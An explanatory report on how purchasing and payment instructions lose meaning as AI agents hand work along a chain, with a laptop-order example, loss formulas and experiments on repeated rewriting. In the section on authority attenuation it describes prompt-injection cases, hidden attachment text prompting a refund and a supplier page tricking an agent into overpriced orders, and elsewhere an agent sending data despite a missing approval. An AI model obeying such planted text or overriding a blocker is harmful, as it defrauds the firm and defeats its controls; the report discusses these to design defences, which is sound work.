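# How instructions keep or lose their meaning between AI agents in procurement and finance

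## How purchasing and payment instructions pass between AI agents

Companies have begun to divide purchasing, invoicing and payment work among several AI agents. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks using tools, such as a purchasing system or a payment service. Agents that share a purchase form a chain, in which each works from a handoff, the message, summary, plan or record it receives from the previous agent. The agent that places the order or releases the money has often never received the original request.

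An instruction has semantic integrity if it still means what its author meant when it is carried out, including its conditions, its limits and the authority behind it. A single bad handoff can destroy that integrity, as can semantic drift, a series of small, unintended changes over several handoffs. In purchasing, the firm may then pay too much, order too soon, buy from a supplier it has not vetted or send money to the wrong account. These errors can go unnoticed because the standard invoice check compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record, but not with the original request.

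### From request to payment

Accountants call the whole path procure-to-pay. *Exploring the Procure-to-Pay Process*, a training course from the German business-software company SAP, lists its steps as purchase requisition, supplier selection, purchase order, goods receipt, invoice verification and payment. A requisition is a department's internal notice to purchasing staff that it needs a material or a service. To find a supplier, purchasers can search existing orders and agreements or, as SAP's *Outlining a General Procurement Process* adds, ask suppliers for quotations. The purchase order then goes to the supplier and states the type, quantity and price.

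According to SAP's *Introducing the Procurement of Stock Materials*, purchasers review requisitions, adjust them if necessary and convert them into orders, and a background job can do the conversion automatically. Rewriting the request was therefore a normal part of purchasing before language models were involved. After the conversion, the order is the central document, and the requisition appears on it only as a reference, if at all.

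Different people usually do different steps. SAP's *Carrying out Requisitioning Solution Process Steps* assigns the requisition and the confirmation of delivery to an employee, the order to a purchaser, and the invoice to an accountant in accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers. In SAP's *Define the Purchase Order Lifecycle*, once the buying firm has reconciled and approved the invoice, the system generates a payment request and the firm's main business system pays the supplier.

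Firms usually check an invoice before payment with a three-way match. Microsoft's *Describe core accounts payable components* lists the three parts as the purchase order, the receipt of goods and the supplier's invoice, which must agree within tolerances the firm sets. In an example from Microsoft's *Three-way matching policies*, a fictional company orders five machines at 8,000 each, plus 3,000 for shipping and handling. All five arrive, and the supplier invoices 8,100 per machine and 4,000 for shipping. The invoice passes because the quantity matches the receipt and the unit price is 1.25% above the order, within the firm's 8% tolerance, even though the total is 1,500 more than the order. In another example, the invoice line for two computers fails because a worker has not yet recorded their delivery. An invoice that fails the match can still be processed unless the firm requires approval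 for mismatches.

*BPI Challenge 2019*, a dataset of real purchasing at a multinational paint and coatings company, covers 251,734 order items and nearly 1.6 million recorded events, performed by 607 people and 20 automated batch users. Some items need a three-way match between order, goods receipt and invoice, while others need only a two-way match between order and invoice. For certain items, the invoice may arrive before the goods. The system then blocks the invoice until delivery, and either a person or a batch process removes the block. A single order line for rent can have twelve receipts and twelve invoices. None of the matching rules in the data uses the request that started the purchase.

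### Which agent does what

A firm can divide these steps finely. In *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026) present a catalogue of 200 agents that they assembled at SAP for a simulation. They describe it as a research representation of enterprise uses, not an inventory of systems in production.

Eight of its agents handle strategic sourcing, which includes finding suppliers, writing requests for proposals and comparing bids. A separate buying agent compares quotes and recommends a purchase. Eleven more agents process invoices. They extract data from PDFs or images, propose tax codes and ledger accounts, perform two- or three-way matching, chase missing goods receipts, handle disputes and look for fraud. In accounts payable, one agent proposes payments and another executes them. The stated aim is to time payments to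 improve the firm's cash position and catch early-payment discounts. Only one agent's description covers checking bank account changes, and that agent is listed under human resources.

The payment step alone can have several layers of agents. *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (Chua, Huang and Wang, 2026) splits it among a conversational agent (which takes in every outside request), supervisor agents, routing agents and an agent that summarizes the process. In such systems, one agent, the orchestrator, reads the original request and divides the work among the others.

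### A request for 40 laptops

Suppose a manager asks for up to 40 laptops from an approved supplier, for at most €48,000 including 20% value-added tax (VAT). The manager also says that no order may be placed before a security review and that payment may go only to the bank account on file. Four agents handle the request in turn. An intake agent turns it into a requisition, a sourcing agent picks the supplier and agrees a price, a purchasing agent places the order, and a payment agent checks the invoice and releases the money.

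The €48,000 consists of €40,000 for the goods and €8,000 of VAT, which allows €1,000 per laptop before VAT. Suppose the intake agent writes "budget €48,000" without saying that the figure includes VAT. The sourcing agent takes it as a limit before VAT and agrees a price of €1,200 per laptop. The purchasing agent orders 40 laptops, 40 arrive, and the supplier invoices €48,000 plus €9,600 VAT. The three-way match passes because the order, receipt and invoice agree. The firm pays €57,600, €9,600 over budget, although none of the four agents made an arithmetic error.

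Each requirement, or mandatory condition in the request, also goes through a different number of handoffs before an agent applies it. The sourcing agent applies the rule about approved suppliers after one handoff. The rule about the bank account matters only to the payment agent, so it has to go through three handoffs and two agents that don't use it.

### Why agents pass on summaries

Designers have several reasons not to send every agent the manager's full request and everything written about it since, even though that would be the obvious remedy.

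A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. In one of the systems that Dhanyamraju and colleagues tested, the planning model first receives a short summary of each available agent and loads full descriptions only for those it selects. The component that sends work to the selected agents has no access to the earlier conversation. Before each step, a model uses the task's context and the results so far to write a new prompt for the next agent.

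Such a plan can lose a condition without causing an error. Each step has a field for constraints (filters, thresholds or conditions), but only the agent's name and the task are required. Before running the plan, the system checks its structure, for instance that every step refers to steps that exist and that no steps wait on one another in a circle. A plan with the step "order 40 laptops" and an empty constraints field would pass these checks. The planner is also prompted to make one step wait for another only if it cannot start without specific data from it, such as an ID, an amount or a classification. The model has to judge whether a finished security review counts as such data.

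Providers also charge for text by the token, a fragment of a word, so a firm that processes invoices in bulk has a clear reason to keep handoffs short. The cheapest system in the simulation used about 9,000 tokens per event in tasks with fewer than ten agents, at a mean cost of 6 cents, and about 66,000 in tasks with 200 agents, at a mean cost of 26 cents. The tasks differed between the two groups, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the number of agents.

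Access rights also limit what agents can share. A sourcing agent does not need the supplier's bank details, and the findings of a security review may have to stay with the security team. Dhanyamraju and colleagues recommend that a system process each user's events within that user's permissions. The simulated specialists in their tests release only the specific information requested, even when they hold more. If a purchasing agent asked such a specialist only for the price, it would give the price without mentioning an outstanding review.

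Firms also separate roles on purpose, following the old accounting rule of segregation of duties, which says that no one should control a transaction from start to finish. Dhanyamraju and colleagues want specialist agents to enforce this rule, along with posting thresholds and approvals, while the orchestrator schedules work, passes context and routes approval requests. This suits rules that apply to every purchase, since the firm can build them into the specialist agents. It helps less when a manager attaches a condition to a single purchase, because the purchasing agent can enforce the condition only if it receives it.

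### How the meaning changes

The misread budget is one of six ways in which a handoff can change an instruction.

| Change | Definition | In the laptop request |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A requirement disappears | The purchasing agent receives the item, quantity, price and supplier, and nothing about the security review |
| Weakening | A requirement becomes advice | "A security review is recommended" |
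| False upgrade of status | Something proposed or pending becomes approved or complete | "Security review requested" becomes "security review done" |
| Widened scope | A permission extends to things it did not cover | A review of one laptop model serves for a different model |
| Altered value or payee | A number, name or account changes | The account printed on the invoice replaces the account on file |
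| One term in two senses | Writer and reader take the same words differently | The manager's €48,000 includes VAT; the sourcing agent's does not |

These changes often occur together, and one can cause another. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from synthetic office tasks such as sharing documents and exporting customer data. In one, a summary omits the fact that an approval is not transferable, and the approval then carries over from the original ticket to a copy, so the omission widens the approval's scope. In another, a note in an agent's memory is treated as authorization, while the duty to obtain approval passes to the next agent without a named owner. An expired exception with a different scope becomes a precedent for going ahead.

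*TRACE* (2026), a paper on tracing agents' errors to their causes, works through a case in which an agent relies on the word "approved" when checking a consultancy's $45,000 invoice. The order's status is "approved", but a separate field shows that the procurement department's approval is still pending. The agent notes that the amounts agree and that the order is approved, and declares the three-way match satisfied. It also ignores a flag on the supplier's record that calls for procurement review, because the written procedure for invoices under $50,000 does not include that check. The procedure is out of date, since the firm's current policy requires review above $25,000. Some of the error therefore comes from the procedure itself, and passing it on accurately would not have corrected it.

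Of the six, a term with two senses leaves the least evidence. Once the intake agent writes "budget €48,000", every later agent can copy the phrase exactly but interpret it differently, and a word-by-word comparison of their handoffs will show no change.

### Loss and tampering

All the changes in the table can happen without an attacker, in which case they are loss. Tampering is deliberate, but the resulting text may be identical. If the payment agent uses the account printed on the invoice because the invoice is the most recent document, that is loss, even if the account does belong to the supplier. If a fraudster sent the invoice to redirect the money, it is tampering, though the payment record could look the same.

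Whether an instruction is lost by accident or changed by an attacker affects the choice of defence. If each agent digitally signed its handoffs, the signatures would expose an intruder who changed the account number between purchasing and payment. They would not reveal the VAT omission, because the intake agent would put a valid signature on its own incomplete summary. An attacker would also target the requirement that prevents the theft, whereas a summary may drop any requirement.

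### Mention and force

Sun and colleagues distinguish semantic availability, which means that information is still present after a handoff, from operational preservation, which means that it still restricts what the next agent may do. A requirement can meet the first condition without the second. In their leading example, someone wants a redacted vendor summary sent out before a deadline. A reviewing agent correctly finds that external sharing needs a security review and that the approval is missing. The handoff mentions the approval but calls it a formality that can be completed afterwards and should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is still missing and requests the send anyway. A check that only searched the handoff for the words "security review" would have found them and missed the problem.

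A blocker is an unresolved requirement that forbids an action until someone meets it. Sun and colleagues describe a blocker by four fields: the stop itself, the unmet condition, the authority that can resolve it, and what the agent may do in the meantime. For the laptops, the stop would be that the purchasing agent must not order yet, the unmet condition would be the incomplete security review, and the authority would be the security team, which can complete it. Until then, the agent may request the review or hold the quotation. The record can be short, provided it keeps these connections. "Security review outstanding" contains only the unmet condition, so the purchasing agent must decide whether an outstanding review is a reason to wait.

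The restriction should end when the security team reports that it has finished and found no objection. A handoff that still forbade the order after that would also misstate the manager's instruction.

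## Mathematical models of how meaning is lost along a chain

The simplest model assumes that a requirement has the same probability ε of being lost at each handoff. The requirement then survives k handoffs with probability (1 − ε)^k and is lost along the way with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^k.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe their model as conceptual. With a loss of 3% per handoff (ε = 0.03), a figure chosen for illustration rather than measured, the total loss is 14.1% after five handoffs and 26.3% after ten. These totals are below 15% and 30% because a requirement already lost cannot be lost again.

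Most purchases have several requirements. Suppose a purchase has six, and each independently survives a handoff with probability 0.97. Over five handoffs there are 30 chances of a loss, so all six requirements arrive with probability 0.97^30, or about 40%. To raise that to 95%, a firm would have to reduce ε, the probability of losing a given requirement at a handoff, from 3% to about 0.17%.

A requirement only has to be preserved until it reaches the agent that applies it. In the laptop request, the price limit and the supplier rule can each be lost at one handoff, the security review at two, and the bank account condition at three. That makes seven chances of a loss. If a condition has a 97% chance of being preserved each time, all four reach the right agent 81% of the time (0.97^7).

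### Control loss in firms

*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) uses a formula for loss of control to explain why firms do not grow without limit. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) quote the argument at length in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*. Williamson defined control as the fraction α of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. A firm with n levels has n − 1 links between top and bottom, so if α is the same at each link, the fraction lost is 1 − α^(n−1). If α differs between links, the fraction that survives is the product of the individual values. For example, if 90% of a top manager's instructions reach the middle manager intact, and 95% of those reach the worker intact, the worker receives 85.5% of the original instructions intact.

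Williamson took his evidence from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, yet participants often believed they had passed on everything important. In one series of eighteen redrawings, an owl became a cat. Williamson held that control loss occurs even when subordinates fully share their superior's aims, so the model can apply to software that has no interests of its own.

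The economists Marris and Mueller questioned in 1980 whether the losses must accumulate, arguing that effective monitoring could shrink the errors. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn replied that no monitoring can make a copy more faithful than its original. This is true if the monitor has only the copy, but a monitor who also has the original can restore what the copy lacks.

### What the last handoff leaves out

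Under the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, processing a message cannot increase the information it carries about its source. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies the theorem to agents. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M a message that an agent writes from C. Then I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M), where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other.

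Suppose two managers each want 40 laptops, and only one of them requires a security review before the order. The intake agent summarizes both requests as "order 40 laptops at €1,000 each from the approved supplier". The purchasing agent receives the same text in both cases, so however capable it is, it cannot tell from the text which order should wait. It could guess that laptops usually need a review, but that would be wrong for one of the managers. It could also check the firm's records, if they include the requirement, but then it would be using information from outside the handoff.

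Access to the original request removes this limit. An agent with the full context could write the same message and then follow the same rule as the downstream agent, so its best possible result is at least as good. But the proof applies to an ideal reader. *PACE* (2026) gives two conditions for the bound to apply in practice: both designs have the same total budget of reasoning tokens, and the single agent does not reason worse as its context gets longer.

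*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) uses a model to compare a single agent with a chain of agents when longer contexts do harm. A single agent's expected loss at each step depends on how much text it has accumulated. A chain gives each agent a shorter text, but every handoff adds to the loss because information is dropped and the summary takes work to write. The chain does better only if the shorter texts reduce the loss by more than the handoffs add. A purchase request of a few lines adds little to an agent's context, so a firm can attach it to every handoff with little harm, unless access rights forbid it. Whether agents then act on the request has to be tested experimentally. The request also won't contain details the manager left out, such as whether a budget includes VAT.

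### What checkpoints change

A checkpoint stops the work until software, another model or a person has compared it with the instruction. The simplest version compares each new handoff with the one before. If it catches and repairs half of the losses, ε falls from 3% to 1.5%, and the loss over five handoffs falls from 14.1% to 7.3%. But a requirement that this check misses is lost permanently, because later handoffs will match one another without it. A checkpoint that compares each handoff with the original request can still catch the omission at every later stage.

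The following figures apply the formula to five handoffs with ε at 3%. The checks are independent, and each catches half of the losses visible to it.

| Checks | Chance of losing a given requirement | Chance that all six arrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 40% |
| At every handoff, against the previous handoff | 7.3% | 64% |
| Once at the end, against the request | 7.1% | 64% |
| At every handoff, against the request | 2.8% | 84% |

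One final check against the request does as well as five checks between neighbouring handoffs, although it helps little if the purchasing agent has already placed the order. If every handoff is checked against the request, the loss levels off at about 2.9% as the chain grows.

These results depend on the checker making different mistakes from the agent it checks. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* multiplies the checker's detection rate by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the probability that the checker shares the cause of the failure. If ρ is 0.4, a checker that would otherwise catch 50% of the losses catches 30%, and the 7.3% rises to 10.1%. Two agents built on the same language model could easily share a cause, for instance if both read "budget €48,000" as a limit before VAT.

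### How far the assumptions hold

Losses are unlikely to be independent, because an agent that drops a whole paragraph loses several requirements at once. If the six requirements were always kept or lost together, all six would arrive 86% of the time instead of 40%. The average number of lost requirements per purchase would stay at 0.85, so fewer purchases would go wrong, but each of those would lose all six requirements.

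One error can also make another more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites repeated runs of Toolathlon, a test of agents that use tools. After a call that departed from the standard sequence, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to deviate, with model and task held constant. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares the formula with 23,392 runs by ten models. Average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, then levelled off at 52.1% on the longest. If errors were independent, Qwen3 30B would be expected to succeed on 33.0% of long tasks, but it succeeded on 22.2%. The paper attributes such gaps to agents that persist in a mistake. However, if the error rate per step stayed the same, clustered errors would leave more runs free of errors, so probably either the risk per step rises during a run or the longer tasks have harder steps. Both papers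 study successive steps in a task, and handoffs between agents may behave differently.

Handoffs also differ in risk. Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that the reliability of a long text from a language model depends on a few key decisions, while most of its tokens carry almost no risk. A purchasing chain could have the same pattern. Suppose one handoff is a free-text summary that loses a requirement 13% of the time, and four others copy fields and each lose it 0.5% of the time. The average is still 3%, and the total loss is 14.7%, close to the figure for equal handoffs. A checkpoint that catches half of the losses at the summary would reduce the total loss to 8.4%. The same checkpoint at one of the other handoffs would reduce the total loss by about 0.2 percentage points.

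The basic formula assumes that errors are never corrected. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) derives the same kind of error growth for a chain of agents under attack, but notes that later agents can partly compensate for earlier errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* includes repair in a three-state model, where a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. With a 3% chance of a new error and a 5% chance that contamination turns into failure, both chosen for illustration, whether a run avoids failure in the long run depends mainly on how often agents detect an error and recover. In a purchase, for example, a run with a wrong account number is contaminated until the payment is sent, at which point it has failed.

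Reports that travel back up a chain can make the loss of meaning worse, at least in theory. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulated a superior who bases each new order on a subordinate's slightly garbled report. Control collapsed suddenly in eight of ten runs, each lasting 100 decision periods. An earlier version, in which the quality of the answers was proportional to the quality of the questions, had produced no collapse. Collapse appeared only after they made answers deteriorate faster than questions, so the result depends heavily on that assumption.

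Finally, the formula treats a requirement as either intact or gone, so it can't represent one that has weakened into advice. A firm that counts the security review as intact whenever it is mentioned will measure a smaller ε than one that counts only wording that still stops the order. The formula also gives every requirement the same weight, although losing the condition on the bank account could cost the whole payment.

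### Authority attenuation

Some controls limit how much harm a lost or altered instruction can do. One is authority attenuation, the rule that no agent may pass on wider authority than it received. Darapaneni and colleagues divide authority into the data an agent may read, the conclusions it may draw about people, the tools it may call and the actions it may take. At each handoff, software grants the next agent only the requested rights that the sender also holds, and records any it refuses.

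In one example, text hidden in an attachment to a citizen's complaint leads one agent to ask a second for a refund of 5,000 rupees. The first agent has no right to make payments, so it cannot give that right to the second. The software therefore blocks the refund without having to detect the attack.

The paper estimates the benefit with the compounding formula. If each handoff has an 8% chance of requesting more authority than the sender holds, 48.7% of tasks end in an unauthorized action after eight handoffs without controls. If attenuation stops 95% of the excess requests, the figure falls to 3.16%, and a check at the point of action that blocks 90% of the remainder lowers it to 0.32%. These parameters are again illustrative. The paper also concludes that removing a handoff is worth more than any classifier, but in its example, going from eight handoffs to seven lowers the uncontrolled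 figure only to 44.2%.

Attenuation limits what later agents may do. If the manager authorizes spending of €48,000 including VAT, no later agent can acquire the authority to pay €57,600. The limit protects the firm only if it is that specific, because agents working under a general departmental limit of €100,000 could make the overpayment without exceeding their authority.

The attenuation rule does not stop an agent from misusing authority it properly holds. Placing the order before the security review requires no more authority than placing it afterwards. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. A supplier's web page tricks it into ignoring a competitor, and it places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. Darapaneni and colleagues model reinterpretation of the goal separately. In their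 model, it affects 34% of tasks after eight handoffs, with or without attenuation.

### Requirements as live state

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* that a system should not rely on its agents to remember requirements or pass them on. They call it constraint drift when mandatory conditions stop governing what agents do. The term covers omitted conditions, widened permissions, leaks of sensitive data through internal messages, logs without evidence that someone authorized an action, and agents that sacrifice a requirement to finish their task.

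The proposed remedy keeps each requirement as a digitally signed record outside the agents' conversation. The record contains a fingerprint of the original wording, a rule that software can test, the rule's scope and priority, an expiry date and a version number. Before any critical action, software checks it against the current records. For the laptops, one record would block the purchase order until the security team had marked its review complete, regardless of how agents described the review in their handoffs. The block would then end for every agent at once.

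Under this design, the survival of a recorded requirement depends on whether someone translated the request into a correct rule at the start, not on the number of handoffs. If the record wrongly gives €48,000 as a limit before VAT, every later check will enforce the wrong limit. Li and colleagues' guarantee therefore assumes that each rule captures its requirement and that no critical action bypasses the check.

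Li and colleagues support the conceptual argument with a replay of 4,979 recorded agent runs from healthcare, finance, law and business, all concerning leaks of private information. A filter on the final output cut leaks there from 27.2% to 2.9%, but private data still appeared in messages between agents in 68.8% of runs. Checking those messages too cut that figure to 3.3%. Because the agents were not running during the replay, they could not react to the deletions. None of the data concerns spending limits or approvals.

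Strict rules can also block legitimate work. In the same replay, the strictest policy let no forbidden information through but removed all the permitted information from the final outputs. More selective policies kept all the permitted information but exposed forbidden information in 1.7% of runs. Li and colleagues would therefore reserve full checks for critical actions. They leave instructions with no obvious software rule, such as "be careful with this data", to written policy, human review or escalation.

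## Experiments on repeated rewriting of texts and files

The formulas for compounding loss need a measured value of ε. The obvious way to measure ε is to pass a text along a chain of language models and compare the result with the original. Researchers call this design a transmission chain. The first model receives a text and a task, such as rephrasing it. Each later model receives the same task, with the previous model's output in place of the original. Bartlett's experiments with stories and drawings had the same structure, as does a purchasing chain in which each agent works only from the last handoff.

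### Telephone games between language models

In an early study with this design, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps from 20 human-written texts. The models had to rephrase each text, continue it or take inspiration from it. The researchers tracked toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, but not whether facts survived. They were looking for attractors, values towards which these properties drift wherever they start. Open-ended tasks produced stronger attractors than constrained ones. Texts after many steps often differed significantly from texts after one step, so testing a single handoff may not show how texts will change over a longer chain.

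*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured whether facts stayed accurate through repeated translation. Small open models translated passages of 100 to 200 words from English into another language and back, 100 times. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then split each version into single claims and checked them against the original. The score is the share of claims that the original supports, so an altered claim lowers it, but a missing claim may not.

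One translation chain, which went through Thai, starts with a news report about a lorry driver who was fined after his load fell off and wrote off a £50,000 car. After ten rounds, a bus has received a fine of $50,000. After 100 rounds, a small car has received $50,000 in compensation. A check for the number 50,000 alone would have passed every version, even though the currency changed, the value of a car became a fine, and the fine became money received.

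The choice of language made a large difference. On news articles, the factuality score fell about four and a half times as steeply through Thai as through French with Llama-3.1-8B, and more than five times as steeply with Mistral-7B. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on less text in some languages.

On the same news articles, chains that mixed languages and models lost accuracy about as fast as Mistral alone did when translating through Thai. With French and Thai as intermediate languages and two models taking turns at random, the score fell to 0.063 by the tenth round and 0.04 by the hundredth, so nearly all the loss came in the first ten rounds. With four intermediate languages, it fell to 0.054 by the tenth round. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that complexity can increase distortion, but the extra translations alone could explain the difference. A round takes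 three translations with two intermediate languages and five with four, so by the tenth round the texts had been translated 30 and 50 times.

In smaller tests on 30 articles, lower temperatures and stricter prompts limited the distortion. Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing words. Close to zero, factuality slipped a little in the first two rounds and then held steady, whereas at 1.0 it kept falling. More of the original also survived when the prompt was stricter in telling the model not to add, omit or modify anything. A text that has stopped changing can still be wrong, though, if earlier rewrites slightly altered it.

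The models in these chains all had seven to nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the results are a poor guide to the size of ε in a modern system. The effects of temperature and prompting may well apply to modern systems too.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of simulated societies of language models, reports a rerun of a telephone game with 15 agents. The original prompt told each agent to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". When the researchers removed that phrase, the message's similarity to its source fell significantly faster. The difference between these chains and chains whose agents were told to be as inaccurate as possible was not statistically significant (P = 0.079), but the comparison was too imprecise to establish that the two behave alike.

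The audit treats the accuracy instruction as a design flaw because it hides how agents behave without it. But a firm wants the agents in its purchasing chain to be accurate, so for the firm the result is a reason to put the instruction in every agent's prompt.

### Chains whose agents can see the original

Errors can shrink along a chain of agents. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains on questions from ten fields, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. They tracked hallucinations, plausible statements without factual support. In chains of three agents, the hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Each agent received the original prompt and all the earlier answers, rather than only the previous answer, so a later agent could correct an earlier one.

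Factual accuracy nevertheless fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The two measures can move in opposite directions because the hallucination score is an average over the claims in an answer. An agent can improve the score by deleting or softening claims that look doubtful, some of which may be true. In a purchase, an agent that cuts everything it cannot confirm might remove the security review along with an invented discount.

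The score combines two methods. Software matches each claim with the most similar statement in a set of verified facts, and a language model separately judges whether the claim is sound. The weaker the match, the more weight the score gives the model's judgment. Jamshidi and colleagues designed the score this way so that it would still work where reference facts are scarce, but as a result it relies most on the model's judgment when there are few facts to check that judgment against.

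*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes semantic drift in sequential handoffs among the 15 risks it studies in simulations. In its sequential workflows, each agent sees only what the previous agent wrote. In related simulations, agents with fixed roles tended to carry on with their own task when an instruction was unclear instead of asking about it. They did worst when the instructions were moderately ambiguous. Very clear assignments worked because the agents followed them, and very vague ones worked because the agents adapted. "Budget €48,000" seems moderately ambiguous, since it looks complete and gives the sourcing agent no obvious reason to ask about VAT.

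### Editing the same file many times

Agents in purchasing and finance also edit files, such as orders, ledgers and price lists. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on this kind of work. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains 310 work environments built around real documents from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

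Laban and colleagues pair every edit with its reverse, so they can score the result against the original file without needing a correct version of the edited one. One accounting task starts from the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organization. The model splits the ledger into separate files by expense category, then merges them back into one file in date order, which should reproduce the original. In other tasks on the same file, the model splits it by the person reimbursed or converts the amounts to euros. Each test consists of ten such round trips, or 20 edits, and the model does every edit in a new session with no memory of the earlier ones. It also receives related documents that it does not need, such as the organization's reimbursement policy.

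Software written for each domain then compares the content of the two versions, ignoring differences in wording or layout that don't affect the meaning. In a recipe, for example, 0.2 kg of butter counts as equal to 200 g, but changing 200 g to 800 g lowers the score sharply.

The results below from Laban and colleagues cover the three best models and, for comparison, the older GPT-4o. A critical error is a round trip that lowers the score by at least ten percentage points.

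| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a critical error within 4 edits | Runs with a critical error within 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 13.2% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 20.9% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 23.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 89.2% | 96.4% |

The three best models corrupted an average of 25% of the content, and the average across all 19 models was about half. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it scores at least 98% after 20 edits. In Python programming, 17 of the 19 models reached that level. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in only 11 of the 52 domains. Earnings statements were among the kinds of document that models handled worse.

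Critical errors account for roughly 80% or more of the damage, although the averages suggest a gradual decline. Most runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro had no critical error. Losses in this test are therefore clustered rather than independent.

The damage also grew more slowly than the compounding formula predicts. GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% after one round trip. At that rate, it would have kept 56% after ten, but it kept 71.5%. Repetition probably explains part of the gap, because each document came with only five to ten kinds of edit and the later round trips reused them. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.4 kept 87.1% when it repeated one edit throughout but 66.9% when the edits varied. Agents in a purchasing chain each do a different job, so the test with varied edits is closer to their work.

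Laban and colleagues varied document size in five domains, including accounting and spreadsheets, and found that larger files degraded more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 kept 91.4% of files with about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% of files with about 10,000. In the main test, removing irrelevant documents raised its final score from 71.5% to 77.8%. Giving every agent the complete history of a purchase could therefore do some harm.

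Stronger models also made errors that were harder to notice. Deleted content accounted for 70–73% of the damage by GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rest was content that was still there but wrong. Counting the entries in a ledger would reveal a missing payment, but not a payment with a changed amount.

When Laban and colleagues gave four models tools to read and write files and run code, all four scored lower than without them, with GPT-5.4 falling to 68.3%. However, the setup was basic, and the benchmark leaves out tasks that a short program could easily do, such as sorting a spreadsheet. If ordinary code copies the account number from the supplier's record into the payment, no model rewrites it, so these results are of little use for judging the risk.

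The design also works only for edits that can be reversed, which excludes summaries, a common form of handoff. In about one step in six, the model made only part of the edit. Partial edits are probably easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high. The newest model in the test dates from March 2026. GPT models had improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in the preceding 16 months, so later models may well have lower error rates.

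### Language models as judges of fidelity

Laban and colleagues tested whether a general method could replace their comparison software, which is laborious to write for 52 domains. They asked GPT-5.4 to rate how closely edited documents matched their originals, from 0 to 100, and compared its ratings with the software's scores. The correlation was 0.63 over the whole sample. It dropped to 0.47 among documents of similar length to the original, where damage does not show up as missing text. At that level, the ratings accounted for about 22% of the variation in the software's scores.

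The judges also tended to rate damaged documents too highly because these still looked like the originals. Measures based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, had the same bias. The telephone game in *The PIMMUR Principles* uses a similarity score of this general kind, so it may have missed small but serious changes. Checking single claims, as the judge in the translation chains did, is probably easier than rating a whole file, but DELEGATE-52 did not test that.

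A firm that uses a language model to check orders against requests could run into the same problem. If it asks the model whether the two match, it can expect the model to notice that half the order is missing more reliably than that one amount is wrong. Asking separately about the payee, the amount, the tax basis and each condition would at least direct the model to the parts that matter.

### The same content in another file format

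An agent can also reach a different decision when only the file format changes. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested four document-processing systems on the same information in four file formats, in a total of 48,000 runs. In 41% of cases, the decision was not the same in all four formats. In the worst case, accuracy fell by more than half (53.63% in the paper's abstract, 56.00% in its introduction).

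In one example, a system built on GPT-4o had to decide which of two patients needed care more urgently. It correctly found no medical reason to prefer either when it read their records in a plain text file. When the same records were in a CSV table, it chose one patient based on the patients' jobs.

Some of the disagreement may come from variation between runs rather than from format. When Zhang and colleagues repeated runs, they found unstable decisions in 45% of cases on average, so the same system might sometimes have reached different decisions on an unchanged file. Format still seems to matter, because routing documents to selected formats cut the rate of inconsistent decisions by up to 44%. Voting among several results helped only a little.

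In about a quarter of cases, the systems cited substantially different evidence when the format changed, and in more than a third of those cases they still made the same decision. An accountant who reviewed only the decisions would not see that the evidence had changed. In a purchasing chain, a sourcing agent might read a supplier's terms as text while the payment agent reads them as a table. Even if both files contain every word, the two agents could rely on different parts of the terms.

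### From text scores to payment errors

None of these experiments gives a value of ε that a firm could use for its payments. Their scores measure how much of a text survives, but the cost of a payment error depends on which part was lost. Under the rules of DELEGATE-52, a ledger that has lost one of its 100 entries can score at most 99%, which would still be enough to call the model ready, even if the missing entry were the largest payment of the month. Conversely, an agent that rewrites "up to 40 laptops" as "no more than 40 laptops" lowers a score based on matching words without changing the instruction.

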